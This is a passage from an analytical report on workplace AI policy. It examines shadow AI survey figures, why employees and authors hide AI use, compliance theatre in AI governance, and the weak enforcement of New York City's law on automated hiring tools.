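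PagerDuty attributes shadow AI partly to vague policies, but its main survey question is about people who thought they knew whether their AI use was allowed. Some of them may have been wrong. Freelancers in the policy-reading study often took permissive policies to be stricter than the clients meant, and an employee who made the same mistake would report breaking a rule that doesn't exist. The survey's closest measure of doubt is the 29% of AI users who would hide their use because they were unsure whether it was allowed.

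Other answers point to excuses like those the traffic-light experiment offered. Although 86% believed their company had policies on AI tools, 81% thought that leaders faced different rules or different treatment under them. That belief gives workers a bad example to follow, even if it is false. 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team that managed AI, and 87% believed their leaders trusted employees to work out which tools were best. An employee could easily take that trust as permission to ignore the list of approved tools.

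Unlike the participants in the experiment, these workers faced penalties. Among those who had used tools they thought were off limits, 48% had received a formal consequence, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback. The question covered any past use, so the answers don't show whether these workers stopped afterwards.

#### Hospitals and health systems

Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference and AI products to hospitals, commissioned CITE Research to survey 518 US health professionals in December 2025. Half were care providers and half were administrators. In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), 17% of respondents said they had used an unauthorised AI tool at work. Another 40% had come across one without using it, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. The headline of Fierce Healthcare's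 *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* combines the two groups, and its figure could be mistaken for the share of staff who break the rules. Fierce Healthcare also reports that administrators were slightly more likely than doctors to have used such a tool, at 19% compared with 15%.

Among the providers who had used unauthorised tools, 45% did so mainly for a faster workflow, 26% out of curiosity, and 24% because the tools worked better than the approved ones. The last group must have known that their employer had approved other tools.

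Only 29% of providers and 17% of administrators were aware of the main AI policies, although administrators were three times as likely to help write them. Even those who thought they knew the policy may have known only part of it. Peter Bonis of Wolters Kluwer said that providers may know the rules for AI scribes, which draft notes from patient visits, and mistake this for knowing the wider policy (HMP Global Learning Network, 2026).

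### Why the figures differ

The figures so far run from 17% to 66%, but they don't measure the same thing.

| What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in a way that broke policies or guidelines, at least once | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | 44% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed, at least once | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | 56% |
| Used a tool they believed company policy did not allow | Office workers who have used AI for work, companies with revenue of at least $500 million | 66% |
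| Used an unauthorised AI tool | All US health professionals in the survey | 17% |
| Used a personal AI account on the company network | AI users at a security company's customers | 47% |
| Ran under a personal identity | Workplace AI conversations | 47% |

Part of the gap between 17% and 66% arises because the health survey counted everyone, including people who never use AI, while the office survey counted only people who had used it for work. If 60% of the health professionals used AI, 17% of the whole group would be 28% of the users. That is still less than half of 66%, so other differences matter too. Hospital staff handle patient records, and they may follow the rules more closely than office workers or be more reluctant to admit breaking them. The office workers also all came from large companies, which are likely to have more rules.

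The time period a figure covers matters as much as its base. About 48% of AI users in the global survey had at some point uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool. Netskope's customers detected an average of 3% of AI users breaking data rules each month. Someone who uploads such data once a year would answer yes to the survey but appear in only one month's logs out of twelve. The logs also include only what companies detect, and half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI apps.

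Survey questions about sensitive data also vary. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll in which the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe asked 6,500 people in seven countries about sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. The 43% figure is close to 48%, but an employee could share information secretly without breaking a rule, or break a rule with her manager's knowledge.

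Most of the survey sponsors sell something that looks more useful if shadow AI is common. This gives them a reason to publicise the largest number, and a headline about banned tools will attract more security managers than one about workers who asked first. Their interest doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to check the question and which respondents the percentage is based on before quoting it.

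### How much comes from unclear rules

An unclear rule causes a breach only if the person would have followed a clear one. By that test, much of the shadow use in these surveys has other causes. Some office workers used tools they believed were banned, and some hospital staff preferred an unapproved tool to the approved ones. Neither group had misunderstood the policy, so clearer wording alone would probably not have changed what most of them did.

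Such surveys may also miss the cases where ambiguity matters most, because people can only report using an unauthorised tool if they know it is unauthorised. Someone who wrongly thinks her personal account is allowed will say she hasn't used one.

The global survey allows a rough comparison because it asked about employers' policies. The third column below shows the share of employees in each group who reported behaviour that broke policies, such as uploading company information to public AI tools. The last column is the product of the two shares, assuming that AI users are spread across the four groups in the same proportions as the employees who answered the policy question.

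| Employer's position on generative AI | Share of employees | Share reporting such behaviour | People per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or guidance | 34% | 56% | 19 |
| Ban | 6% | 67% | 4 |
| No policy | 41% | 33% | 14 |
| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% | 7 |

The last column adds up to 44, which matches the survey's overall percentage for breaking policies or guidelines and suggests the assumption is reasonable. Of those 44 people, 23 knew of a policy or a ban. The other 21 had no policy or didn't know of one, although they could still have broken an older rule on confidentiality.

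Rule-breaking was least common among employees who had no policy or didn't know if they had one, the opposite of what we would expect if ambiguity were its main cause. The table doesn't show that policies cause violations, though, because employers may write policies when their staff already use AI heavily, and employees who know the policy can recognise when they have broken it. The 19 people with a policy also include an unknown number whose policy was as vague as "use AI responsibly". The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers concluded that bans may be ineffective and that having a policy doesn't guarantee compliance (see the later section on behaviour).

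The traffic-light experiment gives a cleaner estimate because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the yellow light. When the rule was clear, 42% of people broke it, and when it was blurred, 61% did. Ambiguity therefore accounted for 19 of every 61 breaches under the blurred rule, or 31%, and the rest would have happened anyway.

The 31% does not apply directly to workplaces. Penalties at work should discourage some breaches of clear rules, which would make the share of breaches due to ambiguity larger. But pressure to work faster and poor approved tools push people to break clear rules, which would make that share smaller. About a third is a reasonable first guess, but the real share could easily be half or double that.

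A survey could narrow the range by asking workers about the last time they used AI outside their employer's approved tools, including whether they knew of a rule at the time, what they thought it meant, and whether a clear ban would have stopped them. The last answer would be the least reliable, because people tend to think they would have obeyed. In the traffic-light task, 42% of participants went through the red light even though the rule was clear and they understood it.

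## Why people hide AI use

Suppose the consultant's firm buys a secure chatbot and tells her in writing that she may use it on client contracts. She has it summarise the forty-page contract, checks every clause, and rewrites the sentences that sound machine-made before she sends the summary to her manager. She has followed the rules, but her manager doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the first draft. Written permission lets her use AI, but she still has to decide whether to tell anyone.

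Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. They excluded anyone whose organisation explicitly prohibited it, so no interviewee was breaking an outright ban. Interviewees still often removed the signs of AI from their work, and some saw doing this well as evidence of their expertise. People who hide their AI use can't pass on useful tips to colleagues. One software engineer hadn't thought of using Copilot for unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code, until he learned at a team meeting that it could help.

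Some people are reluctant to disclose their AI use even when they are proud of the work. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent was not ashamed of using AI to clarify their thinking but was wary of mentioning it because of the stigma. Others would tell colleagues but not clients.

People keep quiet about their AI use mainly because they fear looking lazy or unskilled, expect closer checks on their work, can't tell how much use they have to report, or think everyone already knows.

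### Fear of looking lazy or unskilled

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people that tested whether AI users expect others to think less of them, and whether others do. In one, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or a dashboard tool at work. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and were less willing to tell anyone about it.

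Their worry was justified. In another experiment, people rated employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They judged the AI users less competent, less diligent and lazier than both other groups (Reif et al., 2024, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*). In a hiring task that rewarded participants for choosing well, those who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. The penalty shrank when AI clearly suited the task or the manager used AI too, according to eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*.

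*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which evaluators consistently trusted people who disclosed using AI less than people who didn't. Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). The grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a human teaching assistant and one who disclosed nothing (Glessmer, 2025).

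People who disclosed AI use were trusted less even when they explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, so staying silent is better for a person's reputation only if nobody finds out.

Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in him was 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the measured size.

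Participants who saw the ChatGPT version also rated his way of working as less typical and him as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that AI use looks unusual, which makes people doubt the person's commitment and sincerity and therefore trust the person less. Their data fit that order but can't establish it, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting. If the theory is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary part of work.

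A dismissal letter is also an unusually personal thing to write with a chatbot. Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judge AI use harshly in social tasks but much less so in practical ones such as coding, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. But coders can be penalized too. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. The engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Women may therefore have more to lose from disclosing AI use, and they are also more likely to give up AI under a ban.

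Not every study finds the penalty for women. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictional family doctors. They rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who never did, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics. Younger participants reacted more strongly, so the penalty may not disappear as a new generation enters the workforce. Because the comparison was with doctors who advertised that they never used AI, the study doesn't show what a doctor would gain by saying nothing.

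### Fear of closer scrutiny

A manager who learns that a chatbot drafted a summary may read it more carefully. Extra scrutiny is one of the main purposes of disclosure, but it can make honest employees look worse than their colleagues. Suppose two consultants each make a mistake in 10 of every 100 summaries, and only one discloses using AI. If their manager rereads half of that consultant's summaries and a tenth of the other's, she will find about five mistakes by the first and one by the second, and she may conclude that AI users are careless.

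Students have similar worries. In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), Du and He surveyed 546 students at several Chinese universities and interviewed 22 of them. In *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), they surveyed 324 students learning academic English at one university in China and interviewed 15.

The table shows the survey estimates. A coefficient of 0.48 means that a student who scored one standard deviation higher on the first measure scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the second, holding constant the model's other influences on the second measure.

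| Relationship | 546 students | 324 students |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to be open → willingness to disclose | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Fear of negative judgement → willingness to disclose | −0.31 | −0.29 |
| Uncertainty about AI rules → fear of negative judgement | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Belief that AI use carries a stigma → fear of negative judgement | 0.41 | Not in the model |

In these models, unclear rules make students more afraid of judgement and so less willing to disclose AI use. In the larger survey, that fear also made students feel less safe (−0.26). Multiplying the coefficients along both paths implies that a student one standard deviation more uncertain about the rules would be about 0.12 standard deviations less willing to disclose. The same calculation gives a reduction of 0.18 for stigma and an increase of 0.16 for a supportive teacher. Clear rules may help, but willingness to disclose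 also depends a good deal on what students think their teachers believe about AI.

Both surveys measured everything at one time and asked about intentions, so they can't show that clearer rules would change what students actually disclose.

The interviews suggest why even clear rules may not get students to disclose AI use. Students in both studies felt safer disclosing it when teachers explained what was acceptable. But some expected teachers to check their work more closely if they admitted using AI, and one said that "even if AI is allowed", teachers might still think a student lazy. Another would disclose AI help with grammar or organising ideas but would hesitate if AI had contributed more to the writing. If many students do the same, teachers will be least likely to learn about the heaviest AI use.

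### Unclear reporting thresholds

An employee who wants to be open about using AI has to know which uses to report. In one morning, a consultant might accept an AI spelling correction, ask a chatbot for a better opening sentence, and have it summarise a contract. Some employers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* wanted freelancers to report even minor uses but set no threshold for reporting. Many of these employers had no formal AI policy.

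A yes-or-no question about AI use makes people more likely to hide it because it treats a corrected comma the same as a chapter written by a chatbot. Someone who has used AI lightly may answer "no" to avoid being judged as a heavy user. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that academic publishers' policies ask for transparency but overlook authors' concerns about how disclosure will present their AI use.

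The freelance study proposes a "disclosure ladder". Minor uses would need no disclosure, supportive uses a brief note, and substantial contributions a summary of the process, while fully automated work might need prior approval or an audit. This is more informative than a single checkbox, but it still depends on people agreeing about what counts as "minor", and freelancers and clients disagreed even about drafting emails. Listing the tasks that belong on each step would help.

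### The belief that everyone already knows

Most freelancers who kept quiet did so because AI had become so common that mentioning it felt unnecessary or awkward, like telling a boss which program they used to send emails. Few were afraid of how their clients would react. Many also assumed that clients could recognise AI in finished work, so they may not have thought they were hiding anything. Clients were less confident that they could recognise it.

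Of the 41 freelancers interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and 5 volunteered it. Others mentioned it only on certain projects or added reassurances, for example that they had checked the facts themselves. The researchers then surveyed workers and clients.

| View of disclosure | Workers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Not necessary | 53.8% | 40.7% |
| Worker should volunteer it | 8.6% | 25.9% |
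| Neither of these | 37.6% | 33.4% |

The difference between the groups is modest (d = 0.41), but it can cause misunderstandings. A client who expects workers to disclose AI use without being asked may assume that workers who say nothing did not use it.

A client's AI policy changed what workers thought they had to disclose, but not always in the way the client wanted. When clients allowed AI for minor or major tasks, most of them thought disclosure was unnecessary, while about half of the workers thought they should volunteer it. When clients banned AI, they still expected workers who broke the ban to tell them, but many workers thought it was safer to stay silent because disclosure would only confirm their misconduct.

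Workers were more open about using AI under policies that encouraged it, but mostly because those policies allowed AI at all. Compared with a ban, a policy allowing AI for minor tasks raised the disclosure score by 1.37 points, and one encouraging AI as much as possible raised it by only another 0.28 points. Some workers may also have scored low under a ban because they planned to obey it and would have had nothing to disclose.

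### AI use that journal articles don't mention

Academic journals offer a test on a much larger scale, because many have written rules requiring authors to disclose AI use and anyone can read the published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals. By January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. Of the journals that specified acceptable uses, 96.8% allowed AI for writing and editing, so an author who polished a paper with ChatGPT and didn't mention it was often hiding something the journal accepted.

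He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI writing help in their methods or acknowledgements. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025. But He and Bu estimated from the wording of papers that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies that about 17% of papers used AI.

The ratio is rough. The 17% is an estimate of AI content across a large group of papers, and it doesn't distinguish polishing from ghostwriting. The search would also have missed disclosures that authors made in a cover letter or submission form. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes an analysis that used a different detector and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers it covered. Dividing this by He and Bu's 0.43% still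 gives a very large ratio, about 29 to 1.

The policies had little visible effect on disclosure. About two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies, which is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference, since about 70% of all the journals had one. The comparison is imperfect because the papers in the sample were not spread evenly across journals. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal introduced its policy, so some of the papers may have been published before it.

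The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) had a clearer requirement, and its authors disclosed more often. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) analysed submissions to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that a detector flagged probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use although the publisher required it. This disclosure rate is still far higher than 1 in 40, perhaps partly because AACR counted what authors told the publisher rather than what appeared in print.

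He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure how much AI use they must report and worry that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. They call this a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that failing to disclose is "a lie". Glynn also wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing ends. An author who honestly thinks her editing was light isn't lying, so removing the exemption would make it easier to distinguish her from an author who hides AI use deliberately.

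### Why a clear duty may not be enough

An employer that wants to know about AI use may make disclosure compulsory, but employees may still have reason to hide it. Suppose that telling her manager would lower the consultant's reputation by 10 points and being found out would lower it by 20. If she cares only about her reputation, she is better off staying silent unless her chance of being found out is above 50%. If her firm introduces a clear duty to disclose, with a penalty worth another 20 points if she is caught, that threshold falls to 25%. The chance that anyone will trace a carefully rewritten summary back to a chatbot is probably much lower than that.

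The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a duty that everyone understands can fail, because it makes silence riskier without making disclosure less embarrassing. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply if employers enforce the duty strictly, for example with AI detectors. Strict enforcement would raise the chance of being found out, but detectors can mistake formulaic technical prose or the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, so some people with nothing to disclose would be accused.

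Employers could instead reduce the penalty for disclosure. If the consultant lost 4 points for disclosing instead of 10, she would be better off staying silent only if her chance of being found out was below 10%. Managers might help by being open about their own AI use, since Reif and colleagues found a smaller penalty when the manager used AI. But Schilke and Reimann found that evaluators with a positive view of technology still trusted people less for disclosing, though the drop was smaller. So even if an employer promises not to punish honest disclosure, colleagues may still judge people for it.

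Some people will disclose AI use even when it puts them at a disadvantage. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would readily say that AI had done most of the work, to avoid taking undeserved credit. People like this may only need to know what to report. Freelancers with earlier experience of explicit AI policies were better at judging both what to report and which uses were allowed.

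Asking directly may work better than relying on people to come forward. The most common approach among the freelancers was to disclose AI use when a client asked, and hiding it at that point requires a lie rather than an omission. The JAMA Network's medical journals have required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI use since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. The consultant's manager could similarly ask, with each summary, which parts AI had drafted. Asking every time would present AI use as normal, so answering would probably feel less like a confession.

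## Compliance theatre

A manager who asks about AI with every summary has to read the answers and act on them. The consultant's firm collects signatures on its one-line policy every January, which takes less work. The firm's managers may be content with this compliance theatre, or they may not know what else to put in the policy.

### Why managers might want a vague policy

A one-line policy takes almost no effort. To replace it with rules, someone would have to decide which documents staff may put into which tools, agree each decision with the legal and IT departments, and repeat the process when a tool changed. The one-line policy also gets the firm through simple outside checks. If a prospective client or an auditor asks whether the firm has an AI policy, it can truthfully say yes and show a folder of signatures.

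Vague policies also let managers decide later whether a use was acceptable. A partner who likes the consultant's quick summaries can leave her alone, and if a client complains, the same partner can decide that uploading the contract was irresponsible. In the Fortune survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for shadow AI and 62% thought its risk was overstated, so at least 40% held both views. A policy that neither allows nor forbids particular uses suits those executives.

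A signed policy lets a firm shift blame to the employee when something goes wrong. If a client's prices leak, the firm can produce the consultant's signature and say that the leak broke the policy's requirement to use AI responsibly.

Having staff sign a policy shifts blame more effectively inside the firm than outside it. The client's contract is with the firm, so a junior consultant's signature is unlikely to satisfy the client. The firm also loses time when cautious staff work slowly by hand, and it carries the risk when others use personal accounts. Avoiding blame is therefore a more plausible motive for the person who wrote the policy than for the firm as a whole. A compliance manager can show that he did his job even if the firm loses the client. Few managers would admit to this motive in a survey, and the case for it rests mostly on the fact that they benefit.

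### Why a drafter might have nothing clearer to write

The people who write AI policies may be as uncertain as the people who read them. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes one organisation that was rushing to write its policies after nearly everyone had started using the tools. The study summarises the organisation's position as "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging". Regulated industries such as defence get many of their rules from outside, while companies with no regulator have to write their own.

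*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI policymaking, describes people reusing existing definitions, procedures and templates to reduce the work. An employee who receives a copied template can't tell whether its author was cynical or just short of time. The paper also describes the difficulty of putting older machine learning, generative AI and AI agents under one framework, because a framework broad enough to cover them all is too broad for any particular field. Some participants thought that certain measures were performative or barely enforceable.

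Organisations were already short of expertise before chatbots. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that they lacked skills, faced changing technology and were unsure how to put high-level principles into practice.

The two explanations predict different behaviour after the policy comes out. Suppose the consultant asks whether she may summarise a client contract. A drafter who was only uncertain can now decide a real case and publish the answer for everyone. A drafter who wants to keep his options open will tell her to use her judgement, or answer her privately so that the decision binds nobody else. A firm that has received fifty questions in a year and published no answers can't easily blame the speed at which the technology moves. Many firms probably start out uncertain and then find the vague wording convenient.

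### Edelman's account of symbolic structures

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the same problem one level up, where the employer has to interpret an ambiguous rule. Her 1992 article, "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures", examined how organisations responded to US civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Organisations had to work out for themselves what the term meant and how to measure compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work from the podcast Talking About Organizations.

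Edelman argued that organisations have most room to decide how to comply when a law is ambiguous, when it regulates procedures more than results, and when enforcement is weak. They responded to civil rights law by creating visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination offices and written equal-opportunity rules. She called these symbolic structures and traced their spread with a survey of 346 organisations. A firm that opened such an office showed courts, employees and the public that it took the law seriously, while its managers kept most of their control over hiring and promotion.

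The gap that can open between the office and the hiring is an example of decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures apart from daily work so that the work can carry on undisturbed. At the consultant's firm, the policy is in the HR folder, and people make decisions about contracts at their desks.

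A symbolic structure can still do some good. An equal-opportunity office, for example, may hire people who believe in its purpose and push managers to change. According to the abstract of a later research grant to Edelman, listed on the grants database Grantome, earlier research gave few clues about whether such structures led employees to assert their legal rights. A symbolic structure is theatre only if practice stays the same, and finding that out requires examining the practice.

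### How a symbol becomes proof

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) traced how courts came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance. The law starts out ambiguous, and lawyers, HR professionals and consultants tell employers what it requires. These advisers have some reason to describe the risk as large and their own services as the solution. Employers follow their advice and copy one another, until a firm without an anti-discrimination office looks negligent.

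Managers start to interpret the law's aims as ordinary business aims, such as good morale or fewer disputes. Employees and employers then rely on compliance structures in their conflicts. A worker who feels mistreated may take the complaint procedure as a sign that the firm is fair and drop the matter. If she sues, the firm's lawyers cite the procedure in its defence.

Finally, judges defer to the structures. In 1998 the US Supreme Court let employers defend some harassment suits by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure. Having such a procedure counts towards reasonable care. Edelman objected that judges too often accepted that a procedure existed without asking whether it worked. When judges do this, the procedure becomes part of what the law requires, so organisations in effect help to write the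 law that governs them.

An AI use policy could go the same way without a court being involved. A law firm advises its clients to have one, and the consultant's firm copies a template. A year later, a bank considering hiring the consultant's firm asks for its AI policy and the share of staff who have signed it. The firm replies that it has a policy and all staff have signed it. The bank needs something for its own file, so it adds both questions to the form it sends every supplier. Nobody in this chain has lied, but they also haven't asked whether staff are putting client contracts into personal chatbot accounts.

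Evidence of compliance theatre in AI governance is still thin. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* concludes only that similar dynamics "may already be emerging". *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, proposing that growing regulatory pressure expands visible AI governance without a proportionate gain in control, but it offers this as a hypothesis to be tested.

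*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a workshop study with software developers, reports on a team that already told people when they were dealing with an AI system, as the EU's AI Act requires companies to do. The team's paperwork for that requirement therefore described an existing practice. But for some other requirements, the developers saw no link to product quality and rated the value of the documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". Both kinds of paperwork could look equally complete to an inspector.

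### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what employers do when they can decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. The law regulates employers' use of software that scores or ranks job applicants, not whether staff may use a chatbot.

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary on their website, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

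Whether software must be audited depends on how an employer uses its score. Two companies can buy the same software, and only the one that gives the score the most weight has to have it audited. Each company judges that weight for itself. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

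#### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Null Compliance*. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

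| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both, and even the 5% figure may be too high. The researchers drew their sample at random from a list of 511 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, but they had added to that list the 14 employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search. A random draw of 391 from the 511 would include about 11 of those 14.

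The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons why an investigator might find nothing. The second column of the table below shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Why the students might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
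| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | Not for the notice, but it must still publish the audit |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

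An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing which tools the employer uses and how much weight it gives them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a violation rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

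The unclear rule instead made some employers too careful, as unclear rules do with staff. One posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its software. Another used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

#### Why publishing can cost more than silence

The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the number, but anyone who wants to sue can then use that number as evidence.

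The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 100, the expected penalty for that year is about $5,500. A discrimination case could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

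Even a good audit result may mean little. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many tools that seemed to pass could fall below the 0.8 threshold once the researchers allowed for applicants whose race or sex was missing from the data. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that also found hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

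#### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. He called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints and received two in that period (Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026)). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

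The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had taken the 32 from lists of employers that had already published audits. The check therefore left out the majority of employers, which had not published audits and where an unaudited tool would be.

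In June 2025 the department's commissioner had told the City Council that the agency hadn't received a significant number of complaints and would "maintain a culture of compliance" through education. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to look for violations that nobody had complained about. A job applicant rarely knows that software rejected her, so the lack of complaints is almost no evidence of compliance. Yet the department treated it as proof, much as the courts Edelman studied treated complaint procedures.

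The uncertain-drafter explanation also has support here. In the same appearance, Mayuga (2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*) said that a bias audit was an undefined concept when the law passed, that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new money for the work. These problems explain a slow start, but they explain less well why the regulator's daily work also differed from its formal procedure two years on, when staff weren't using the department's own "Enforcement Workbook" or asking the city's technology office for help with possible violations.

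The department has since changed direction. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, argued in *Remarks as Prepared* (2026) for clear rules and vigorous enforcement rather than reliance on disclosure, although his examples were mostly about pay and prices. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports a larger budget and staff for the department and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

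### Testing the usual workplace measures

Many AI policies come with an annual attestation, a training video and a promise to "keep a human in the loop". Any of these could work, but the figures institutions usually collect, such as the share of staff who signed, can't show whether they do.

#### Annual attestation

In an attestation, employees sign to say that they have read the policy and will follow it. Suppose 40% of the consultant's colleagues break the rules by using personal chatbot accounts for client work, and that 95% of rule-followers and 90% of rule-breakers sign the form. Then 39% of those who sign are breaking the rules, which is close to the 40% among all colleagues, so the firm learns almost nothing from the signatures.

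Usage logs would give better evidence. The firm could randomly choose half its staff to sign the attestation in January, ask the rest to sign in July, and compare the two groups' use of personal accounts from February to June. It would need about 360 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of staff using personal accounts. If the two groups behave the same, the attestation is useful only for assigning blame.

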